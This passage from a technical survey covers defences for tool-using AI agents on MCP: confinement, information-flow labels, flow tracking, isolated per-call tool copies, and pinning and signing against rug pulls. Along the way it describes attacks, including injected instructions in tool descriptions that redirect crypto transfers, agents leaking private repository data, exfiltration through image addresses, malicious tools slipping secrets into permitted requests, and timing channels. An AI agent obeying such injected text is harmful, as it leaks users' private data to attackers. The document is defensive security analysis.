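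A check for the three labels will therefore flag many agents that have done nothing wrong. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that reads web pages and writes reports. A rule that looks only at the path from one tool to the next raises an alarm even when no sensitive content passes along it. The alarm correctly identifies something that could happen, but if most of a company's agents trigger it, it doesn't help the security team decide which agents to deal with first. The team has to rely on the scores for that, and Snyk's descriptions don't report how accurate the scores are.

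Willison would probably accept that many agents fail. He argues that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably, and that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. He advises users who combine tools to avoid having all three ingredients together. That is the safest course, but it rules out a lot of useful work. Separate sessions, narrower permissions and approval before data leaves can each break the dangerous paths while allowing more of that work.

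An agent can use separate sessions to read public issues and work on private code. Invariant Labs proposes a rule for GitHub that allows only one repository per session. In the Pacman case, this would have blocked the agent when it moved from the public repository to a private one. Invariant Labs says the rule preserves full functionality within its boundaries, but a developer who needs to change two repositories together would have to split the work. The rule also covers only calls to repositories, so the agent could still copy a local file into a public repository.

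Separate sessions can still form a toxic flow if data carries over between them, for example through a shared memory or folder. In another example from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory and includes it in a report three days later, in a new session.

Narrower permissions reduce what an attacker can reach. The agent could not have read the private repositories if its GitHub credential had covered only the Pacman repository. Noma recommends credentials that belong to one user, cover only the task and expire. A company can also let an agent send data only to a list of permitted addresses, but it has to keep the list up to date. In a case called ForcedLeak, an agent made by Salesforce leaked customer records through an image address because the image's domain was still on Salesforce's list of permitted domains.

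The client can keep all the tools but ask the user to approve each call that would send data out. In the 17-tool example, it would ask about four tools and let the other 13 run. With fewer requests, users may be more willing to read each one. The dialog must show the destination and the complete text, because shortened dialogs have hidden stolen data before. Even then, the user may not recognise private data that the agent has summarised or reworded.

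Some leaks don't involve a call that the client can hold for approval. If the client automatically loads images in the model's answers, data can leave in an image's address before the user can react, so the client maker has to block such images or restrict where they come from. For ordinary calls, a client could further reduce approval requests by asking only when the session has already read both untrusted text and private data, but it would have to track data flows while the agent runs.

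## How can data flows be limited while the agent runs?

Three kinds of defence restrict or trace an agent's data flows during or after a session. Confinement restricts the files and hosts that a server's process can reach. Information-flow control restricts which recipients may get a particular piece of data. Flow tracking looks for signs that earlier data influenced a later call, even if the model has reworded that data.

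### Limiting what a server can reach

A local server runs with the user's privileges, even though it may need only one folder and one website. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permission system modelled on Android's app permissions. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each capability to a particular folder, web address or environment variable (a setting, often a credential, that the operating system passes to a program). AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges, and adds only the approved ones.

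AgentBound restricts network access by looking up the IP addresses of the permitted hosts and setting the container's firewall to block all other traffic. In one test, hidden code in a Google Maps server switched to a different host, and the firewall stopped the connection.

AgentBound installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so any code that runs during installation has open network access. The firewall also filters by IP address rather than domain name, and several websites can share an address, so allowing one site may also allow others at the same address.

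Few servers have a manifest yet, so AgentBound includes a program that uses language models to write one from the source code. The paper reports that these manifests are 80.9% accurate, but that figure is based on only 21 verdicts from developers. The researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and got no reply for 74% of them. The published percentages correspond to 17 acceptances and four rejections. In a second check, the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 popular servers, and 28 of the generated manifests matched exactly. The rest had 29 differences, and 23 of these were capabilities that the generated manifest left out, which would stop a server from working properly but wouldn't expose the user.

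Bühler and colleagues also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks in eight and missed those in five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBound blocked only some of them. One of the five missed cases was a shadowing attack, in which a time server's description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the agent made with another server's tool. Both servers stayed within their permissions, so AgentBound did not block the attack. The researchers wrote or checked all the manifests, so the test shows what correct permissions can stop, but not how often users would choose correct ones. The container increased a server's startup time by up to about 0.4 seconds and added less than a millisecond to each operation.

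MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta open-sourced in May 2026, enforces similar limits with small programs that it loads into the Linux kernel. (It is a different system from the scanner MCP-Guard.) Its policy covers the files a tool may open, the programs it may start and the hosts it may contact (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*). MCPGuard-Dynamic can also reapply the policy at each call, which allows narrower permissions than one policy for a whole session.

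Neither system examines what a server sends to a permitted host. In the GitHub case of May 2025, the private data left through GitHub itself, which the GitHub server has to contact, so a host allowlist would have let the data through. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of MCP-style software, found that permissions for individual calls also cannot inspect sensitive content that an agent sends as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

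### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to the data. Suppose a company labels its salary sheet "hr" and an invoice "finance". It also gives each possible recipient a clearance, which is the set of labels that recipient may see. If ℓ(x) is the set of labels on an item x, and c(d) is the clearance of a recipient d, the system allows the item to go to the recipient only if

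ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

that is, only if the clearance includes every label on the item. An outside service that extracts text from scanned documents might have a clearance of {finance}. It may receive the invoice but not the salary sheet. Anything derived from several items gets all their labels, so a summary of both documents has the labels {finance, hr}, and the service can't receive that either.

These labels protect secrecy. A second kind of label records integrity, meaning how trusted the data's source is. A rule can then prevent low-integrity text, such as a public web page, from determining who receives a payment.

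A model's output is difficult to label because anything it writes after the salary sheet enters its context could contain salary data. It is safest to label all its later output "hr", but then the agent can soon send almost nothing to anyone.

CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, limit this spread by keeping some data away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan as a program, based only on the user's request. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the outside text. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the labels on each value, and checks the policy before every tool call.

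FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), updates its labels as the agent works. It can hide selected tool results from the planning model so they don't affect the labels on what the model writes afterwards.

With suitable labels, either system could have stopped the GitHub leak at the last call. The contents of the private repositories would have had a secrecy label, and a public pull request isn't cleared to receive data with that label. The check doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's instructions, so it works even if they are new.

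### What the labels cost in completed tasks

Flow rules also block legitimate work. Most measurements of this effect use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while their tool results contain text designed to take control of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL, with its policies on, completed seven of the 21 tasks involving Slack. TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, completed 15 with the policies off and eight with them on. The FIDES paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo compared with unprotected systems.

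*SPA* (2026) explains in more detail why tasks fail. Its agent writes a complete plan before it reads any tool results. The flow rules lowered the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because they rejected about 53% of plans before execution. The rejected plans typically passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that required trusted input. Many ordinary requests require this. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, the amount and the account number have to come from the email.

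In the SPA results, the rules may have added little security. Only four attacks succeeded without them, because an agent that fixes its plan in advance leaves injected text little to influence. With the rules, none of the 949 attack runs succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by 24 percentage points.

AgentDojo's attacks may understate the benefit, which would make the trade-off better than it looks. *APPA* (2026) left the benchmark out of its evaluation because the newest models resist its attack texts without any defence. If no attack succeeds against the unprotected agent, a test can measure only a defence's drawbacks.

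Flow rules don't always reduce task success. In *Environment Steering* (2026), they raised it on AgentDojo by 12.7% on average over five models and lowered attack success by 23.7%. One likely explanation is that an agent has a better chance of finishing the user's task if it ignores the attacker. If so, the gain should shrink as models become more resistant to attacks. The results for Kimi K2.5 fit this explanation. The model was already nearly perfect without the rules, and adding them stopped the remaining attacks but also blocked some safe actions.

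How much work an agent completes also depends on what it can do after the system blocks a call. APPA describes a system that suggests a permitted way to continue or hands part of the work to a separate branch. In a test with long office workflows, agents completed 35.0% of tasks without the suggestions and 56.5% without the branches, both less than with the full system. No attack succeeded in either case. Deployers comparing products should therefore ask what happens after a block, even if the products enforce the same rules.

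Splitting the work between agents can also help. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different arrangements without running a language model. Labels spread less when there were more agents, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, four agents have six connections and eight have 28. Assigning sensitive tool calls to particular agents also reduced the loss of useful work.

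### When the model has reworded the data

Label-based systems are cautious because they can't detect whether a model's output contains the private data. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues presented in April 2026, tries to determine this from the agent's log after the run. For each call the agent made to a sink, such as a tool that sends email, the program searches for evidence that text from an earlier source influenced the call.

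NeuroTaint checks the most direct evidence first. During the session, it adds a unique marker to each source's text where it can, then checks whether the marker appears in the later tool call. Next, it checks for wording shared by the source and the call. To detect paraphrasing, it compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. It compares the whole source first and then small pieces of it, because a short passage in a long web page has little effect on the comparison with the whole page.

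Text can also influence a call without appearing in it. A fake policy email might make an agent forward other messages to a new address, even though none of those messages quote the policy. For these cases, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained neutral text. It also saves its labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a source in one session with a call in another.

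The language model only predicts what the agent would do with the neutral text, because NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two emails each contained instructions to make the same call, the agent would still make the call with either email replaced, and the check could miss the influence of both.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Data or influence passes from a source to a sink in only half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint's recall of 93.5% and precision of 92.1% correspond to 187 of the 200 flows caught and 16 false alarms, a false positive rate of 8%. At those rates, if only one in 100 calls involved such a flow, about 11% of the alarms would be correct.

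On TaintBench, NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. A detector that raised an alarm on every scenario would have scored 0.667, higher than FIDES. However, the benchmark puts FIDES at a disadvantage because FIDES is meant to block risky paths in advance, and TaintBench counts a flagged path as an error if nothing harmful passed along it.

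Cai and colleagues also designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint checks for. They labelled each scenario by the behaviour they designed it to produce, which may differ from what the model did in a given run.

NeuroTaint's audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, but it runs too late to stop a leak. It is therefore most useful to an analyst tracing which document or web page led to a suspicious call. The audit needs a log of the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its tool calls. The study excludes attacks that use images or look-alike Unicode characters.

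### A document reader that keeps the salary sheet

NeuroTaint follows data through the agent, and the label-based systems rely on each tool to handle its inputs properly. Aun and colleagues examined what happens if a tool doesn't do what its publisher claims. Their main example is a signed tool that reads scanned documents using an outside service. The signature proves who published the code, but not what the code does.

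Clients usually start a local server once and keep it running, so the same process handles every call in a session. Suppose the agent first gives a tool a salary sheet labelled "hr". The tool reads the sheet as intended, but hidden code keeps a copy in memory. Later, the agent gives the tool an invoice labelled "finance". The tool needs to send the invoice to its outside service, and the policy permits this. The hidden code adds the salary sheet to the same request.

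None of the defences above detects this problem, because what each one checks is in order. The destination is on the allowlist. An information-flow system records that an invoice went into the tool and the text of an invoice came back. A tracker that reads the agent's log also finds nothing, because the tool sent the extra data itself.

The attack breaks what Aun and colleagues call invocation purity, the assumption that whatever a call sends to a destination depends only on data that the destination may see. CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply based mainly on the tool and the current call's inputs, so the labels are correct only if the tool keeps nothing from earlier calls. A host allowlist works without this assumption, but a company relies on the assumption if it takes a host being permitted to mean that the host gets only the data meant for it.

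A tool can also break the assumption within a single call. Suppose the agent gives the tool the invoice, with the salary sheet as a reference. The agent is allowed to see both documents, but the outside service should get only the invoice. Hidden code in the tool can copy salary data into the request that sends the invoice. Restarting the tool before every call would prevent the first attack but not this one.

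The researchers ran the document reader under MCPGuard-Dynamic in a session of six calls. They tried all seven MCPGuard-Dynamic configurations three times each, and the document reader leaked data from earlier calls every time. The four configurations that used the kernel controls blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host, as designed, but the design doesn't cover the contents of a permitted request.

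They also tested CaMeL's interpreter with handwritten plans. A tool received a private email in one call and repeated it in its reply to the next call. CaMeL labelled that reply public and let the plan send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the plan from sending the original email there. The attack worked only if the deployer had declared the tool free of side effects, because CaMeL otherwise blocked the tool's first call. They could not obtain any code for FIDES, so their claims about it are based on the FIDES paper.

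To test allowlists more generally, Aun and colleagues used a language model to generate versions of a note-reading tool with hidden code. They kept 91 that did the tool's normal job and leaked data when no defence was active. An allowlist stopped all 71 versions that sent data to an attacker's host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. The overall rate of 78% therefore depends on how many versions of each type were in the set. An attacker who expects an allowlist will send data to a permitted host if one can pass it on.

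### Copies that hold only permitted data

Aun and colleagues propose controlling what data the tool's code can see, whatever the code does with it. They call this germline execution. The system loads the tool into a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it makes temporary copies of this process and destroys them when the call ends.

In the call with both documents, the system first compares the labels with the clearances. The outside service may see only the invoice, while the agent may see both documents, so the call needs two copies of the tool. The first copy receives the invoice but only the name of the salary sheet. It sends its request to the service through a broker, a trusted program that handles all the tool's network traffic. Hidden code can run in this copy, but it has no salary data to add to the request.

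The second copy receives both documents and produces the result for the agent. If it also tries to contact the service, the broker compares the request with the first copy's instead of delivering it. If the two match, the broker passes on the service's earlier reply. A difference may indicate hidden code, and the system can rerun the tool to check whether the salary sheet caused the difference.

Before a tool runs, the system uses the destinations listed in the tool's manifest to decide how many copies to make. If the number depended instead on which hosts the tool contacted, hidden code could send out a secret one bit at a time by choosing whether to contact a permitted host. In a test, a tool sent all 64 bits of a secret this way, but none when its destinations were declared in advance.

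For the main experiment, the researchers wrote malicious versions of five servers that handled documents, databases, web requests, code checking and email. They ran 51 attack cases three times each. Every protected item contained a random marker, and a run counted as a leak if a marker reached a recipient without clearance for it.

| Defence | Attack runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
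| The same, with labels on tool results | 108 (70.6%) |
| Labels and confinement | 51 (33.3%) |
| Labels, confinement and a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One temporary copy per call, with all the inputs | 9 (5.9%) |
| Temporary copies separated by clearance | 0 |

The fifth row is an ablation, a test of the system with one component removed, here the separation by clearance. It shows that a clean start for each call isn't enough if one copy still holds everything. The fourth row is useful to companies that can't adopt a research prototype, because confinement and a new process for each call reduced leaks from 108 to 15 using established techniques.

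Starting a new process for each call is slow, though. In the timing tests, this took roughly 100 to 290 milliseconds per call, while germline execution took 10 to 49 milliseconds for calls that needed one copy and 97 milliseconds for one that needed three. In a harmless session of 33 calls, 31 needed only one copy. Across 780 calls, four unmodified official MCP servers gave their usual output, apart from the current time, but their median response times rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the delay, since a complete task with a language model took about two seconds with or without the protection.

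### When the protection holds

Aun and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, what a destination receives can't depend on data it isn't cleared to see. The proof covers any hidden code, so it is stronger evidence than the zero in the table. The researchers wrote all the attacks themselves, and repeating each one three times provides little evidence about attacks that other people might devise. But the proof applies to a model of the system, so it guarantees a company protection only where the prototype matches that model.

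The system's protection depends on the deployer's labels and clearances being correct. If someone mislabels the salary sheet "finance", the system will let the outside service have it. The tool's author lists the destinations in the manifest, but a false list can change only how many copies the system makes, because the deployer still decides what each destination may see. The operating system's kernel and the broker must also be free of exploitable faults.

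The proof does not cover timing. A tool could encode a secret in how long it takes to act, and another copy could measure the delay. Running the copies one after another reduced this channel's rate from at least 38 bits per second to at most 0.61. Even at the lower rate, a 256-bit key could leak in about seven minutes.

The prototype works with local Python servers on Linux. Tools that keep notes in their own memory lose them after each call, unless developers change the tools to store notes through the broker. The system can't copy a remote server, so it assumes that each reply may contain anything the server was ever cleared to receive. This assumption stopped a dishonest remote tool from leaking data, but when the tool was honest, it blocked all three attempts to publish something, while ordinary labels blocked only one.

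Germline execution also deals only with disclosure. Hidden code could still send a permitted service a harmful command that contains no private data, such as an instruction to delete files. Text on a web page can also lead the agent to send private data to the wrong person through a tool that is working properly. Information-flow control is still needed to prevent that, and germline execution can supply it with more accurate labels.

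### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it stops | What it misses | What the deployer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement (AgentBound, MCPGuard-Dynamic) | Access to unapproved files, programs and hosts | Private data in a request to a permitted host; misuse of a permitted tool | A list of folders, programs and hosts for each server |
| Information-flow control (CaMeL, FIDES) | Flows through the agent to a recipient without clearance, and untrusted text in sensitive arguments | Data that a tool secretly keeps or mixes in; wrongly labelled data | Labels, clearances and rules for each tool, and tolerance for blocked tasks |
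| Flow tracking (NeuroTaint) | Nothing directly, but it identifies the likely source of a harmful call, even after rewording | Data that a tool sends by itself; some indirect influence | Full logs, a list of sources and sinks, and someone to check the alarms |
| Temporary copies (germline execution) | Leaks by a tool's own hidden code, including to permitted hosts | Timing signals, harmful commands, and mistakes by the agent | Labels and clearances, declared destinations, and a trusted broker and kernel |

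Confinement is the easiest method to start with, because a list of folders and hosts is much shorter than a set of labels for all of a company's data. It helps most with servers that need to reach few hosts, or only hosts that an attacker can't use. Labels are worth the extra work when an agent regularly handles data that only some of its recipients may see, as in the example with salaries and invoices.

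The approaches act at different points, so a company can combine them, but Aun and colleagues did not measure how well germline execution and MCPGuard-Dynamic work together. With remote servers, a company can control only what its agent sends and what the agent does with the reply.

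## What changes after approval, and what do pinning and signatures catch?

Permissions, labels and allowlists are based on the server as it was reviewed, but the server can change the next day. Any change in what a server advertises or does is called drift, and harmful drift is called a rug pull. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, but a reworded description or a new release can look the same from outside whether it comes from a careful maintainer or an attacker.

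### Five kinds of change

Suppose a company approves a weather server on Monday. By Friday, any of these may have changed:

- the tool definition, if the server now sends a different description of get_weather
- the package version, if the maintainer has published a new release and the user's machine has installed it
- a dependency, if the package has the same version number but installs a newer copy of someone else's library
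- the remote address, if the registry entry now points to a different host
- the behaviour, if get_weather does something new behind the same definition

One event can cause several of these, since a new release often rewords descriptions and updates libraries too.

How much warning a user gets of a change depends on where the server runs. *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool definition at any moment, or on a timer, without any action by the user. A local server's code normally changes only when the user installs an update, which the user could inspect first, though the same article says few people do.

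A local server's tool definitions can change without the user changing them, contrary to Totten's (2026) claim in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*. The server is a program that composes its reply to tools/list each time, so its code can send new text after a certain date or download the text from the web. Pinning the program's version therefore doesn't necessarily keep its definitions the same.

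### What list_changed tells a client

MCP's notice that a server's tools have changed, notifications/tools/list_changed, prompts the client to fetch the new list but not to ask for approval again. The July 2026 revision, now in force, changed how clients receive the notice but not its purpose. Clients now have to opt in to change notices by opening a subscription, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every tool list must also come with a lifetime in milliseconds, during which the client can treat the list as fresh. The lifetime in the specification's example is five minutes.

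*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the lifetime, explains that many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long connections that notices need. If a notice arrives before the lifetime ends, the notice takes precedence. Neither the proposal nor the specification's rules on listing tools require the client to ask the user about the new definitions.

The Model Context Protocol still allows a server's tool list to change over time, so a server can send one tool description on Monday and another on Tuesday. A new rule prohibits the list from varying only as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, and a malicious server can ignore that rule.

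A malicious server could set a very long lifetime to keep clients on an old list. McCaffrey judges this risk minimal because clients can ignore the value. In a rug pull, the old list is safer than the new one because it contains the definitions the user approved. A long lifetime does more harm after a repair, when clients may keep using a poisoned definition that the maintainer has withdrawn.

Not all clients act on the notice, either. In a feature request titled *MCP*, a user reported that Cursor's command-line client ignored the notice and fetched the new list only after a restart. Ignoring the notice delays a harmful definition until the next session but doesn't stop it. The operator of a malicious server also has no reason to announce a change. To catch changes, a client therefore has to check every list it receives, with or without a notice.

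### An approval tied to a name

A client that asks for approval can still miss a change if it keeps a poor record of what the user approved. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, describe such a fault in Cursor in *CVE-2025-54136*.

A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists tool servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor prompted the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval only to the name. If someone later replaced the command, Cursor ran the new one every time the user opened the project, without prompting again.

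Developers often share these files through a common repository. In the researchers' test, the file first contained a harmless command. After the user approved it, the researchers replaced it with a command that gave them remote access to the user's machine. A new command can start a different program, so this one edit can change the package, dependencies, tool definitions and behaviour at once.

The attacker needs write access to a branch the user is working on, or a way to write files on the user's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. But one hijacked developer account could be enough to reach every colleague who had approved the entry. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the fault a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

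Check Point reported the fault on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval request.

The current specification warns that a server's self-reported name may not be unique and that clients shouldn't rely on it to tell servers apart. A client should therefore attach an approval to the server's exact command or address.

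### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, the package postmark-mcp was available on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

The security company Koi reports that the package's author copied the code of Postmark's real server from GitHub and published 15 versions that worked as promised. In version 1.0.16, the author added one line that put a hidden recipient on every email the server sent. Koi says nothing else changed. If so, the model received the same tool definitions as before, and each call still sent the email.

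It is unclear how long the author had to build trust. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days.

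The size of the theft is also uncertain. Koi, which sells a product that detects such packages, estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the author, but calls this figure a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads, or 300, were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, which sells secure email, counts 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Neither number measures how many people's emails the author received.

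Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the added line. Comparing the tool definitions would have shown no difference. A list of permitted hosts would probably have failed too, because the server had to contact Postmark anyway and the hidden recipient was part of the email. The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but it remained on machines that had already installed it.

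Users who avoid impostor packages can still install a malicious release. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), a record in an open vulnerability database, lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of an MCP server package as malicious. The package was published under the name of the software company Postman. The record links to reports on an attack in November 2025 that compromised several well-known npm packages.

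### How often registry entries change

These cases show that an approved server can turn harmful, but not how often servers change. Kraishan, whose registry census also supplied the scanner results above, compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. The versions date from September 2025 to August 2026, so the comparison covers at most eleven months.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 | Expected among 50 |
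|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% | 26 |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% | 18 |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% | 6 |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% | 5 |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% | 3 |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% | 2 |

The last column applies the rates to a company that uses 50 such servers. About ten would have changed and one would have moved. These figures would overstate the changes for 50 servers drawn from the whole registry, because 59% of the registry's servers have published only one version.

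Kraishan calls a change silent if the names and identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and reports silent changes in 40.6% of the 8,900 servers. But every rewritten description counts as silent, even if the only change is a corrected typo. These descriptions are the registry's short texts about each server, not the tool definitions that the model reads. The registry doesn't store those definitions, so nobody can tell from its records how often they change.

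The 40.6% may also be slightly too high. It corresponds to 3,612 servers, which is exactly the sum of the 3,242 with a rewritten description and the 370 that moved. If any servers did both, the total counts them twice, unless other silent changes happen to make up the difference. The true share is at least 36.4%.

The 370 moves matter most for security, because calls may now go to a different operator. Kraishan does not claim that any were malicious and thinks most were routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. A move affects only clients that look the server up again. A client that saved the old address at installation keeps using it until someone updates the entry.

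Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. This is measured from when the developer publishes the first version, not from when a user installs the server, so it doesn't quite support Kraishan's conclusion that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. Many developers probably correct mistakes within hours of a first release, and a user who installs the server six months later may see no change for a long time.

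Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. If 7% of the unchanged servers had a finding, this ratio would mean about 18% of the others did. The study can't show that one causes the other. Larger and older codebases also had more findings, and they may publish more versions and so have more chances to change. The comparison doesn't adjust for size, age or number of versions. Silent change is still a useful reason to look at a server's code sooner, because anyone can detect it from public records.

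### Pinning a definition, step by step

Definition pinning compares each tool list with the one the user approved. Suppose the approved description of get_weather contains a typo, "loction".

At approval, the client stores the tool's complete definition, including the title, both schemas and the annotations. It leaves out the list's lifetime, which belongs to the reply rather than the tool. JSON allows the same content to be written in many ways, so a server may reorder the fields, add spaces between them or write a letter as an escape sequence. The client therefore puts the definition in a standard form by decoding the message, sorting the fields by name and writing them out in one fixed way.

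This step must not alter the text inside the fields. If the client removed invisible characters first, a definition with a hidden instruction could become identical to the clean one.

Next, the client computes a hash, a short number that a function such as SHA-256 derives from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different text with the same hash. Each time the server sends its list, the client repeats these steps and compares the new hash with the earlier one before the model receives the text.

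| What the server sends later | Hash | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same fields in a different order | Same | None |
| "loction" corrected to "location" | Different | Harmless |
| An added instruction to put private data in the location argument | Different | Data theft |
| The same definition, with new code behind it | Same | Unknown |

The hash doesn't show how large or serious a change is. A corrected typo and an added instruction both produce a completely different hash. The client therefore has to keep the approved text as well, so it can show the user both versions with the differences marked. That display needs the same care as the first approval view, or an attacker can hide the added text in it.

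While the user decides whether to approve a changed tool, the client should disable the tool and keep its new definition from the model, because a poisoned definition can manipulate the model even if the agent never calls the tool. The client could instead let the agent keep using the tool with the old definition, but the server's code may have changed too.

Some details of the protocol can cause false alarms. A server may show different tools to different accounts, so the client needs a separate record for each account. Long lists arrive in pages, and McCaffrey notes that a change between two pages can produce duplicates or gaps. The client should then fetch the whole list again. The new revision recommends that servers send their tools in a fixed order. This helps a client that hashes the whole list, but separate hashes for each tool are better because they show which tool changed.

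Pinning doesn't show whether the first definition was safe. If the server was malicious when the user approved it, the client will preserve the malicious text.

Some products that could block changed tool definitions don't yet do so automatically. Totten's company, Zuplo, sells a gateway, a program that sits between a customer's agents and its tool servers. In June 2026, he wrote that blocking changed definitions was the right direction but that the gateway did not yet do it automatically. It could hide tools that the customer hadn't selected. It could also log every call, which helps an analyst reconstruct a rug pull.

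### Pinning packages and hosts

For a local server, the user can pin the exact package version. If the command that starts the server omits the package version, the installer may fetch the newest release without asking. A version number doesn't guarantee the contents of the package file, so a careful client also records a hash of the file. Kraishan recommends that clients record this hash and the host of each remote server on first use, and tell the user about any later difference.

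Dependencies need their own pins. A package at version 1.4.2 may accept any 2.x release of a library, so two users who install it a week apart can run different code. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version, and usually the hash, of every library the package installs. The reviewer should check the same lock file that users will install from.

Pinning also blocks fixes, so a user who never updates is safe from a malicious new release but remains exposed to every fault found in the old one. A common compromise is to wait before installing a release, so that others have time to find problems. In the postmark-mcp case, the malicious version appeared on 17 September, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) followed nine days later, on 26 September. A one-week wait would have been too short, but two weeks would have been enough. However, two weeks may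 be too long to wait for an urgent security fix, and waiting only helps if others install the release sooner and find its problems.

A host pin makes the client stop if a remote server's address moves to another host. It would have flagged all 370 moves in the census, including the harmless ones. It can't detect a new owner who takes over the same host, or an operator who changes the code there.

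### When every change asks for approval

After Cursor's fix, even an added space triggers an approval request. An attacker can therefore change very little without triggering one, but users may stop reading the requests if most concern trivial edits. Shen and colleagues list this problem, consent fatigue, among their 38 threats. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly users of MCP clients stop reading.

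The census recorded 16,627 changes across 8,900 servers. At that rate, a company with 50 servers would see roughly 93 changes over eleven months, or about two a week, though a few servers that publish constantly push up this average. If 1,000 employees each had to approve every change, there would be 93,000 requests, compared with 93 if a security team decided for everyone. Changes to tool definitions would add to this number. The same company might have 800 definitions to watch, since Kraishan recovered about 16 per repository.

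Ranking the changes can reduce the work further. Only 441 of the 16,627 changes moved an address to another host, equivalent to two to three for the 50 servers. Kraishan argues that such a move should always require new consent. These requests would be rare enough that users could read each one carefully.

| Response | Changes it suits |
|---|---|
| Block until a person approves | A new host, hidden characters, a reference to another server's tools, a new tool that can send data out |
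| Put in a queue for review | A new package version, a reworded description, a new argument |
| Record without asking | A different order of fields, a removed tool |

trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* offers practical advice for the middle group. Most alerts come from ordinary updates, in which a maintainer rewords a few descriptions. The article suggests sending changes that coincide with a new version to a review queue instead of raising a security alarm. That is sensible as long as someone really reviews the queue. The malicious code in postmark-mcp also arrived in a new version, so a version number that explains a change doesn't make the change safe.

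Edits should not be ranked by size, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a rule and changing a few letters can redirect a payment. An attacker could also make a definition harmful through many small edits that each look trivial. The client should therefore compare each new definition with the last one a person approved, even if it has accepted minor changes automatically since then.

### What a signature proves

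A hash pin flags every update as a change from what the user approved. A digital signature lets a client recognise updates from the same publisher. The publisher uses a private key to sign a hash of the package or definition. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The check fails if even one byte changes afterwards.

Shen and colleagues recommend signing tool definitions and propose content-addressable packages, whose names are derived from a hash of their contents, so changing the contents changes the name. Rashidi describes ETDI, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt and colleagues that adds OAuth and access policies to tool definitions. It is meant to stop rug pulls and tool squatting, in which a malicious tool takes a name that users associate with a trusted one. Rashidi points out that a properly registered tool can still hide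 text from the user, so ETDI doesn't replace an accurate approval view.

The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed all 16 versions with his own key, and every check against that key would have passed. A client that required Postmark's key would have rejected the package from the start, but the user would have had to know that the package should come from Postmark. For the Postman package, a signature check would have caught the malicious versions if the attackers could publish releases but didn't have the signing key. If the company's build system signed every release automatically and the attackers controlled that system, the malicious versions would have had valid signatures.

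None of these checks covers what the code does, so the signed document reader that leaked salary data would pass them all. A remote server's signature can cover its definitions, but it can't show which code produces the results.

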